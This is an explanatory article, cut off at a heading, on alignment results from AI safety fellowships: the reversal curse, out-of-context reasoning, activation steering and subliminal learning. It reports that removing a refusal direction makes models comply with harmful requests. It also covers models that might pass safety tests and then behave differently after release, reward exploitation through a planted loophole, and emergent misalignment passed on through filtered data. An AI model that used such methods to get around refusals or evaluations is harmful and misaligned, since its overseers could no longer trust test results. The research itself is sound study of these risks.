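# Influential alignment results from AI safety fellowships

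## Which programs are these, and what did their fellows find?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence do what people intend, and AI safety is the wider effort to keep AI from causing serious harm. Much of the work in both now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI safety fellowship is a months-long program in which junior researchers carry out a safety project, mentored by an established researcher. Fellows, called scholars in older documents, receive a stipend and usually a budget for computing.

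Five findings from such programs have become common reference points in research on language models. One of them comes from two papers by largely the same team. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can act on a fact that appeared only in its training data, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This ability is known as out-of-context reasoning. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) then described a gap in what models learn this way. A model trained on the sentence "A is B" does not learn from this that B is A.

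The other findings concern traits and behaviours. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, changed the topic and mood of a model's writing by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state while it ran. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced the refusal of harmful requests in 13 chat models to one direction in their internal state, and got the models to comply by erasing it. Two findings from 2025, subliminal learning and persona vectors, come from Anthropic's fellowship. In subliminal learning, a model passes a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait. In Anthropic's example, a model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal state that correspond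 to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter, and researchers can use them to measure or change those traits.

### How a fellowship runs

MATS, a program in Berkeley and London, publishes details of its selection process. Applicants begin with a general form, short written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass this stage and want to do empirical research then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding test alone takes three to five hours. After that they apply to "streams", each a research agenda with one or more mentors. The mentors read the applications, often add their own interviews and tests, and rank the people they would like to work with. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching procedure combines the two sets of rankings into a single offer.

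Mentors' judgement weighs heavily in admissions. In summer 2023, MATS admitted 69 of 461 applicants to a training phase, and 60 of them went on to do research with 15 mentors. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0 to 31%, and one mentor took nobody because no application was good enough. The organisers considered mentors' time their scarcest resource, and would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admitting a weak one. They did not select for academic seniority, and for 77% of the cohort, the highest degree they held or were studying for was a master's or lower.

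Fellows and mentors usually spend the early weeks of the program settling the scope of the project. They meet for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and exchange messages in between. Some mentors direct the work much more closely than others. A research manager on the program's staff also checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. Fellows hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

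Neither of those milestones is a finished paper. After the twelve weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which requires their mentor's endorsement and a favourable blind review of the two milestones. About 75% of fellows continue, and according to MATS (2026), extensions make up roughly 60% of all the time that fellows spend in the program. A result from a "twelve-week fellowship" may therefore have taken a year of work.

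### MATS, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week paid trial run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The trial took ten hours a week and had one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Participants worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each then wrote a post explaining an existing piece of alignment research more clearly and fully. SERI said Hubinger would use these posts to decide who went on to a two-month program of original research, with problems taken from Hubinger's own list of problems.

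The program was then called ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The organisers had theory in mind, but the program soon expanded beyond it. For the winter 2022 cohort, SERI advertised 17 mentors, including Alex Turner, Neel Nanda and Owain Evans, who between them supervised the four papers from 2023 and 2024 described above. By the end of 2023, the organisers had dropped "SERI" and renamed the program ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. About a third of the summer 2023 projects built tests or demonstrations of model behaviour, and another fifth studied the internal workings of models. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. The standard format is 12 weeks plus the optional extension, although the autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December.

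The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time, with projects that last three months. Participants work 5 to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, and the round ends with a "Demo Day" attended by people from safety organisations. SPAR also invites graduate students to apply as mentors. Kairos, an organisation that works to grow the field, has run the program since the spring 2025 round. A year later, SPAR offered more than 130 projects in a single round.

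Unlike the other two programs, Anthropic's is hosted by an AI company, whose own staff serve as mentors. Anthropic announced it in late 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time for six months without becoming employees. The company said it wanted every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. The first cohort met its mentors in March 2025. Since then, more than 200 people have taken part, and Anthropic has shortened the term to four months. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor.

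### Where the five results come from

| Result | Published | Fellows | Mentor | Program | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | August 2023 | Lisa Thiergart, David Udell, Ulisse Mini | Alex Turner | SERI MATS | Independent of AI companies |
| Out-of-context reasoning and the reversal curse | September 2023 (both papers) | Lukas Berglund, Asa Cooper Stickland, Max Kaufmann, Meg Tong | Owain Evans | SERI MATS | Independent of AI companies |
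| Refusal direction | June 2024 | Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso (SPAR); Arditi, Aaquib Syed (MATS) | Nina Panickssery (SPAR); Neel Nanda (MATS) | SPAR, then MATS | Independent of AI companies |
| Subliminal learning | July 2025 | Alex Cloud, Minh Le | Owain Evans (last author) | Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic |
| Persona vectors | July 2025 | Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi | Jack Lindsey (last author) | Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic |

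In both papers on out-of-context reasoning (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues; Berglund, Tong and colleagues), the team thanks SERI MATS for support throughout the project and states that Evans managed it. MATS lists the same four people as its fellows on its pages for both papers. Mikita Balesni is not among them, although Balesni was one of five joint first authors of the earlier paper and discovered the reversal curse with Cooper Stickland while working on it. Anthropic lists the subliminal learning work among its fellows' publications. The last author of a machine-learning paper is by convention its senior researcher, and so the likely mentor, but author order doesn't prove this.

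A result could be said to originate in a fellowship because the idea arose there, because fellows did the work there, or merely because one of its authors had once been a fellow. The last definition would include too many results. Arditi, for example, was a MATS fellow before becoming an Anthropic fellow, so persona vectors would count as a MATS result too. The programs' own lists already overlap. Anthropic credits its fellows with a project in which AI agents found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts, and MATS includes the same project among its publications.

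The most workable test for including a result is whether fellows did a substantial part of the work during a program or its extension, under a mentor from that program. Requiring the idea to have originated in the program would exclude too much, because mentors often bring the idea with them, and under Anthropic's procedure they are expected to. The test doesn't determine who deserves credit for the idea, or whether the same people would have found the same thing elsewhere.

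The refusal work meets the test for two programs, SPAR and MATS. Arditi and Obeso started it in SPAR under Panickssery, who had first proposed looking for a refusal direction, and in 2023 they posted initial experiments on one model, Llama-2 7B Chat. Arditi then continued in MATS under Nanda, together with Syed. Arditi and colleagues report that Obeso ran the early experiments in which adding a vector to the model's internal state got past its refusals, that Arditi found that removing a single direction was enough, and that the two of them ran all the experiments in the final paper. MATS's page on the paper names only Arditi and Syed as fellows. That is correct as a record of who attended MATS, but it leaves out SPAR's part in the work and Obeso, the paper's second author.

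Activation addition is harder to credit to fellows, because its first author, Turner, was the mentor. Turner, Thiergart and Mini gave SERI MATS as their affiliation. Udell is listed as an independent scholar, but MATS's page on the paper counts Udell as the third fellow, alongside Thiergart and Mini. Turner and Thiergart, with Peli Grietzer, had already used the method to redirect a small network trained to solve mazes before it was applied to language models. With three fellows on a team of six, the paper still qualifies as fellowship work, but it is weaker evidence of what junior researchers can do by themselves. A MATS organiser, replying to comments on the 2023 retrospective, made the modest claim that the program "helped pioneer" activation engineering, the family of methods that includes activation addition, and this seems about right.

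### Inside a language model

All five results concern the training or internal workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind these language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2-XL, the model Turner and colleagues used in their main experiments, each vector has 1,600 entries.

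The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer makes two additions to it. The attention step computes the first addition from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones, and in this way information travels along the text. The second comes from a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which uses only the vector at the position itself. If *x* is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, then, leaving some technical details aside:

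*x′* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

*x″* = *x′* + MLP(*x′*)

The next layer receives *x″* and does the same. Every step adds to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, rather than replacing it, so whatever an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks the next token using these probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text.

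Activations are the numbers a model computes in this way for a given token at a given layer, and they change with every text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the attention and MLP steps. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one text to the next. Altering activations changes the model's behaviour only while the intervention lasts, whereas a change to the weights is permanent. For a ten-token prompt, the inputs to GPT-2-XL's 48 layers amount to 10 × 48 × 1,600, or 768,000 numbers, so researchers seldom try to read them one by one. Instead, they look for a direction, which is a particular combination of the 1,600 entries that rises and falls with some concept or behaviour.

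Activation addition, the refusal direction and persona vectors all depend on open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, for example Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and then record and edit its activations. With a closed model such as GPT-4, outside users can only send in text and get text back.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model after pretraining, the main round of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and the result is called a base model. Companies fine-tune base models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An experimenter might fine-tune one on a few dozen invented facts to see what it infers from them.

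Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and trains only a correction, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix whose width is the rank, and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 1,600 rows and 1,600 columns, it has 2.56 million entries, while at rank 8 *B* and *A* together have 25,600, or one percent as many. The rank also limits what the correction can do. At rank 1, it can only push the matrix's output back or forth along a single direction. The permanent version of the edit by Arditi and colleagues is a rank-one change of this form, although they calculated it directly instead of training it.

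Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so researchers can fine-tune some models without open weights. In the out-of-context experiments, the team fine-tuned open LLaMA models itself, and for the reversal curse Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned the closed model GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. They judged what GPT-3 had learned entirely from its answers and the probabilities it assigned to them.

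## What can a model infer from its training data, and why does it fail to reverse a fact?

In in-context reasoning, a model uses facts given in the conversation, as when a user pastes in a refund policy and asks whether a purchase qualifies. Anyone who reads the conversation can see what the answer is based on. In out-of-context reasoning, the facts come from training, and the model writes out no intermediate steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model that must answer immediately who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer Camilo José Cela, the model has to combine Swift's birth year, 1989, with the list of laureates. It has probably not memorised the answer, since few people are likely to have written that question down.

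In 2023, Berglund and colleagues on Evans's team began studying this ability because it might undermine safety tests. They were concerned with situational awareness, meaning that a model knows it is a model and can recognise whether people are testing it or using it. Models train on papers and code that describe safety tests. A model that could connect a prompt to the paper describing its test might pass the first time it saw the test, then behave differently after release. Its overseers might notice if it reasoned in writing, so the researchers did not allow written reasoning in their experiments. They thought models like GPT-3 had very weak situational awareness at best, so they looked for a simpler ability that situational awareness would require and that small models might already show.

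### Seven invented chatbots

The team made up seven chatbots, named them after animals and gave each a task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of these chatbots, but not on any examples of them doing their tasks. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and checked whether it did that chatbot's task. The prompt didn't mention German, so if the model answered a question about the weather in German when given the name Pangolin, it would be acting on a description from its training.

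Before this training, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 2% averaged over the seven tasks. Training it on 300 identical copies of each description brought the score to at most 6%, and the team attributed the rise to noise in the automatic grading. Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Also including worked examples for three chatbots that were not part of the test raised it to 42% with the best wording of the prompt. Worked examples without paraphrases had no effect. The paper leaves open why paraphrases matter so much, but they make the experiment more realistic, since ordinary training text also repeats a fact in many wordings.

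These averages combine tasks with very different scores. Averaged over three training runs with the extra examples, GPT-3-175B produced Quokka's stock phrase almost every time and the right antonym about 70% of the time, but scored zero on answering in German. Later papers use the Pangolin example to explain the result, but the largest model failed that task under these conditions. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, and the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best average there was 9%, although with one particular prompt GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. The results are good evidence that the ability exists, but they vary too much with the prompt's wording to reliably show how often a model would use it. Even the smallest models could recite a chatbot's description, but larger ones were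 better at acting on it.

The team also tested whether such knowledge could help a model exploit its own training. It fine-tuned two versions of LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, but left the descriptions of Pangolin out of one version's data. Both then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well. The prompt, in English, addressed the model as Pangolin and asked for a film review. The score for a reply *y* was

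*R*(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 × german(*y*)

Here sentiment(*y*) runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and german(*y*) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The uninformed model wrote increasingly positive reviews but never found the German bonus, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. The informed model was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16.

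In the earlier test, LLaMA-7B had answered as Pangolin in German only about 9% of the time. That is probably enough for reinforcement learning, which strengthens any high-scoring behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally. After this training, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The experiment is artificial, since the researchers planted both the loophole and the documents that revealed it, but it shows how reinforcement learning can turn a weak tendency learned from documents into a strong one.

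### A fact that works in only one direction

The reversal curse first appeared in print in the chatbot paper's list of limitations. A model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not produce Smith's name when prompted for the mayor of Icardsville in that year. The follow-up paper tested the effect in a controlled experiment. Two other groups found it by other methods at about the same time.

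Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities that GPT-3 could not have seen in its earlier training. They then trained the model on sentences that put the name first for 30 of the celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for another 30, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. The researchers added further facts in both orders so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

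When GPT-3-175B was trained on facts with the description first, it gave the right name for 96.7% of questions containing the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of questions containing the name. When the facts had the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the team required an exact match, which is harder to achieve with a long description than with a name.

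A model might still have learned an association too weak to decide its answer. To check, the team compared the probability the model gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the same data. The team found no significant difference in any of twelve training runs, three at each of four model sizes. Changing the training settings, using a data set of 40,000 documents, and switching to Llama did not help either.

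Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. GPT-3 models of every size did so correctly between 97% and 100% of the time. Since the models can handle the logic, the problem must lie in how training stores the fact or how the model retrieves it.

However, not every sentence can be reversed. Many people are doctors, so "Alice is a doctor" does not make Alice the only correct answer when someone asks for a doctor. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse in terms of a relation *R* and its proper inverse *R*⁻¹, such as "parent of" and "child of". A model shows the curse if it learns *A R B* but cannot infer *A* from *B* and *R*⁻¹. The statements about the invented celebrities have a proper inverse because each description fits only one person.

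The paper's best-known example is weaker evidence, partly because real parents and children meet this condition less neatly. The team asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When the team gave it the parent and asked for a child, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Cruise as her son.

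Outsiders don't know what text GPT-4 was trained on, so they can't tell which facts appeared in its training data in only one order. Berglund and colleagues therefore call their conclusions from this test "somewhat tentative". The test also used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already answered correctly in one direction, which biased the comparison toward that direction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. To check this last possibility, the team tested Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, and found that they too named parents far more reliably than children. The celebrity test suggests that the effect occurs in models in everyday use, but the case for the effect itself depends on the tests with invented facts.

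### What causes the failure, and what repairs it?

Berglund and colleagues only sketched an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", each adjustment makes B more likely after A. This may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. The adjustment doesn't take into account whether the model will later need to predict A from B, so the representation of B may not change.

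Next-token training raises *p*(B | A), the probability of B given A, without changing *p*(A | B). Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* using GLM, which can train on either next-token prediction or blank infilling, where the model fills in a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides. They fine-tuned the same GLM models on the same invented celebrities with each method. After next-token training, the models never produced the right name in reverse. After blank infilling, the smaller model did so 88% of the time and the larger one 74%. Since only the training objective differed, this is strong evidence that the objective is at least part of the cause. The team also adapted Llama to a similar objective and gained about 70 percentage points.

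Developers who want to keep next-token prediction can change the text instead. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on every document twice, once as written and once back to front. Reversing word by word works badly because it turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which the model struggles to convert back. Keeping names whole worked better, as did cutting the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversing the order of the chunks. With random chunks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 went from 0% to 99% on reversing facts it had learned name first, and from 4% to 70% on those it had learned description first.

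The method has limits. In a set of 100,000 invented biographies, models trained this way could recover almost every full name from a person's complete details, but almost none from the birth date alone. Gains on real knowledge were modest. A small model pretrained partly on reversed text named a given parent's celebrity child within ten attempts in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on ordinary text with the same computing power. Because half of its training went to reversed text, it also scored lower on standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6 against the other model's 49.4.

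The order in which a fact is written also affects which kinds of question a model can answer about it. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities and added a four-option multiple-choice test. Models that had learned a fact name first could hardly ever produce the name from the description, scoring below 4%, but they picked the right name from the options 65 to 78% of the time. When the fact was learned description first, models could produce the name unaided, scoring 85 to 94%, but did about as well as chance when choosing between four names.

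Lin and colleagues trace this result to the models' tendency to start from names when recalling facts. They asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, and the subject of that fact was nearly always a person's name. If the training data always put the description before the name, a model that starts from the name can't recall the fact. One model wrongly credited "Abyssal Melodies" to Xavier Pendleton, one of the answer options, and chose him.

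Lin and colleagues take the success with name-first facts as evidence that models grasp that A and B are the same but recall this poorly in reverse. However, a model given four names could also recall each name's description, which is the direction it trained on, and choose the name that matches. It would then need no link from description to name, and the models' tendency to start from names suggests that this is roughly what happens.

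*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) also gives some reason to doubt that repaired models treat a fact as reversible. The researchers put a partly masked copy of each sentence before the full sentence, so that the model had to work out the missing words from both sides. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's accuracy on the invented celebrities from near zero to 45%. But when they never masked A, the entity that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. The model apparently has to be trained directly to predict A from B.

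They then compared the model's activations for a fact and for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear classifier given the difference between two facts' activations could not tell whether the second fact was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. The model seems to have stored the reverse as a separate fact. The researchers acknowledge that the test would miss a non-linear connection, but the result suggests that a model can score well on reversals without having learned the general rule.

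In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) brought a 1-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks by changing only the mix of training data. They also proved that even a single-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse with their recipe. They argue against the view, which many researchers had come to hold, that the failure is an inherent limit of models that predict text from left to right.

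| Change to training | Model | Reverse accuracy with standard training | Reverse accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks (Lv and colleagues) | GLM, 2 billion parameters | 0% | 88% |
| Filling in blanks (Lv and colleagues) | GLM, 10 billion | 0% | 74% |
| Adding text with its chunks reversed (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion, name first | 0% | 99% |
| Adding text with its chunks reversed (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion, description first | 4% | 70% |
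| Putting a masked copy before each sentence (Coda-Forno and colleagues) | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Near 0% | 45% |
| Identity bridge (Ma and colleagues) | 1 billion | Near 0% | 50% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the tests and scoring rules differ, but the standard training column is consistent. Between 2023 and 2026, separate teams using different models all reproduced the original failure.

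### How do newer models fare?

People who use recent chatbots will seldom notice this failure to reverse a fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for whichever name or item comes later in the source text, and reverse questions asked for the earlier one. The researchers first checked whether each model could complete the original passage, to distinguish facts it had never stored from facts it had stored but could not retrieve. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reverse questions about 74%. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions.

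The nine-point gap is far smaller than the gap between GPT-4's scores in 2023, but the two tests are too different for this comparison to measure progress. The parents of celebrities are mostly obscure, while a fact from Wikipedia may well also appear elsewhere in the reverse order. The near-zero results with Gemma 3 show what happens when a fact appears in only one order. Larger and more varied training data can hide the curse for well-known facts without removing its cause.

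Written reasoning hides the reversal failure further. When GPT-5 could think before answering, its gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from nine points to two. It is not obvious why thinking should help, since these are simple facts that need no chain of deductions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Gemini 2.5 Flash and points to two mechanisms. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and the related facts it writes down make the right one easier to retrieve. The model is then no longer reasoning out of context, since its steps are written out.

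Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions, and the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. The objection to Lin and colleagues applies here too, because a model that sees the options can check each one in the direction it learned.

Models have improved more clearly at combining facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) still reported that models struggle to chain several facts from training without written steps. But in experiments Ryan Greenblatt ran in 2025, recent models linked two and even three facts without such steps, which Evans describes as a notable update on past work. The 9% from 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

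### From scattered clues to emergent misalignment

Unlike the chatbot test, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) never stated the crucial fact in the training data. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between a known city and "City 50337", a code for Paris. One statement, for instance, said that City 50337 lies 16,900 km from Sydney. No single statement identified the city, and the team left out all known cities within 2,000 km of it. When asked to name the city behind such a code, models gave the right answer 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. They could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between local foods from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of the probability on the right one.

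In other tasks, models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the function that linked them, such as *x* + 14. Models trained on single coin flips could give some indication of how biased the coin was. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. The team used the probabilities the models gave to correctly sort 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 of GPT-4.

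The models probably inferred the pattern during training, rather than by recalling many training examples when they answered. To test this, the team put up to 200 of the same examples directly into the prompt and did not allow written reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse on every task this way than it had after fine-tuning. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the team had chosen tasks to show what fine-tuning could do.

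The functions also seem to be an exception to the reversal curse. Models trained to predict *f*(*x*) from *x* could work backwards from *f*(*x*) to *x*, although they had never seen the pairs in that order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to invert simple arithmetic in pretraining, and only had to apply that skill. By contrast, the pairing of Uriah Hawthorne with "Abyssal Melodies" is arbitrary, so a model can only memorise it.

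A model might piece together dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen, from hints in other documents even if a developer deleted every explicit description of it from the training data. The researchers thought 2024 models were unlikely to do this in realistic cases. Performance was unreliable even on toy problems, and worst when the hidden pattern was complex, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

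Later experiments tested what models could infer about themselves rather than about the world. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer the risky option in a series of choices. These models could then report that they were risky, as Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. A model trained on insecure code likewise described its code as insecure.

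Betley's team found that a model fine-tuned to write code with security holes began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the podcast episode *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, Filan described its replies to innocuous questions as "comically evil". Other teams produced the same kind of broad change by training models on risky financial advice or on examples of cheating to get a high score. The effect isn't confined to bad behaviour, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). A model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act in general as though it lived in the 19th century.

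Emergent misalignment may involve the same kind of inference as the Paris experiment, with the model inferring a character from its actions as it inferred a city from distances. But a broad shift in behaviour does not prove that the model has inferred anything. Evans, an author of both papers, lists emergent misalignment among "miscellaneous related papers" and not with the work on connecting the dots.

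Fellowships account for only part of this later work. Treutlein, Choi and Betley did the research for *Connecting the Dots* as fellows of the Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, with Evans as last author. Most of the research that explained or repaired the reversal curse came from university and company teams, including Renmin University, Meta, Alibaba and Google. Emergent misalignment is more loosely connected to fellowships. Betley had been an Astra fellow the year before, but that is not enough to credit a program with the result, and Evans by then led research at Truthful AI, a non-profit.

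## Can a model pass on a trait through unrelated data?

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Companies use this to make cheaper versions of large models, and they often filter the teacher's outputs first to keep its faults out of the student. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a trait can pass through such a filter even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait. No one has been able to find a clue to the trait by reading these outputs, whereas in the hidden-city experiment a reader with a map could have worked out from the distances that City 50337 was Paris.

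### From an owl-loving teacher to an owl-loving student

The team created a "teacher" by giving a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) saying that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers and threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Finally, they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

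The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* (2026). A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal, chose owls 12% of the time. The second student is a better comparison than the untrained model because training on any numbers might change how a model answers questions about animals. The team got similar results with other animals and with trees, and when they fine-tuned the teacher to prefer owls instead of prompting it.

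It is less clear that the student "prefers" owls in any full sense. One reader who reproduced the result found that the student also named the owl more often when asked for its *least* favourite animal or for any three-letter word, so part of the effect may be that the word "owl" became more likely in general. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found students that brought up the teacher's animal unprompted in short stories and answers to everyday questions, so the change can go beyond one-word answers.

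Cloud and colleagues also tested a harmful trait, using a teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Students trained on numbers this model generated also gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, as Scientific American reported. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed "eliminating humanity".

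Few companies train models on random numbers, so the experiments with more ordinary data matter more in practice. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the team kept only solutions that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Developers train models on such reasoning, and filtering for correct and harmless text is the sort of precaution they would take.

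The team checked whether the filters had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to classify the data by trait, put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it picked up the trait that way, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

In a further test with different base models, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a hidden reference to owls, Qwen should have learned from it too. Traits also did not pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although all three split text into tokens in the same way. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

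### Why would the student move towards the teacher?

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for the role of the shared starting point. Its core is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing squared error. Suppose the original model has parameters *θ*, and a small change *d* turns it into the teacher, whose parameters are then *θ* + *d*. Let *f*(*θ*) be the list of outputs the model gives on the training inputs, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. For a small *d*, the teacher's outputs are approximately

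*f*(*θ* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*θ*) + *Jd*

The student also starts at *θ*. Its error is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, and the gradient of that error at the start is −*J*ᵀ*Jd*. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a learning rate *η* the student's first step is

*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with *d*:

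*d* · *s* = *η* *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = *η* |*Jd*|²

A squared length is never negative, so the first step cannot point away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs were.

The same calculation applies to traits. Suppose the teacher was made by one small training step on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". Then *d* is the direction that reduces the model's error on that sentence fastest, and a small step with a positive inner product with *d* also reduces it. The student therefore gets slightly better at predicting the owl sentence, even if all its training inputs were numbers.

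Suppose a model has two parameters and one output, with *J* = (1, 2) and *d* = (1, 0), so the teacher differs from the student only in the first parameter. Then *Jd* = 1, and the student's step is *η* times (1, 2). The inner product of this step with *d* is *η*, which is positive. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, 0.2), and its distance from the teacher falls from 1 to about 0.92. The step also changes the second parameter, which was the same in the teacher and the student. With a learning rate above 0.4, that change would outweigh the improvement in the first parameter and leave the student further from the teacher than it began, which is why the theorem requires a small step.

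Now let *J* = (0, 1) and keep the same *d*. The output doesn't depend on the first parameter, so *Jd* = 0. Teacher and student give identical outputs, so the student has no error to correct and its parameters don't change. The theorem allows for this case, in which nothing transfers.

The argument fails if the student starts from different parameters. The student's derivatives are then different, and its error reflects every difference between the two models, not just the small change that made the teacher. Its first step could therefore point in any direction relative to *d*.

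### Does the theorem explain the result?

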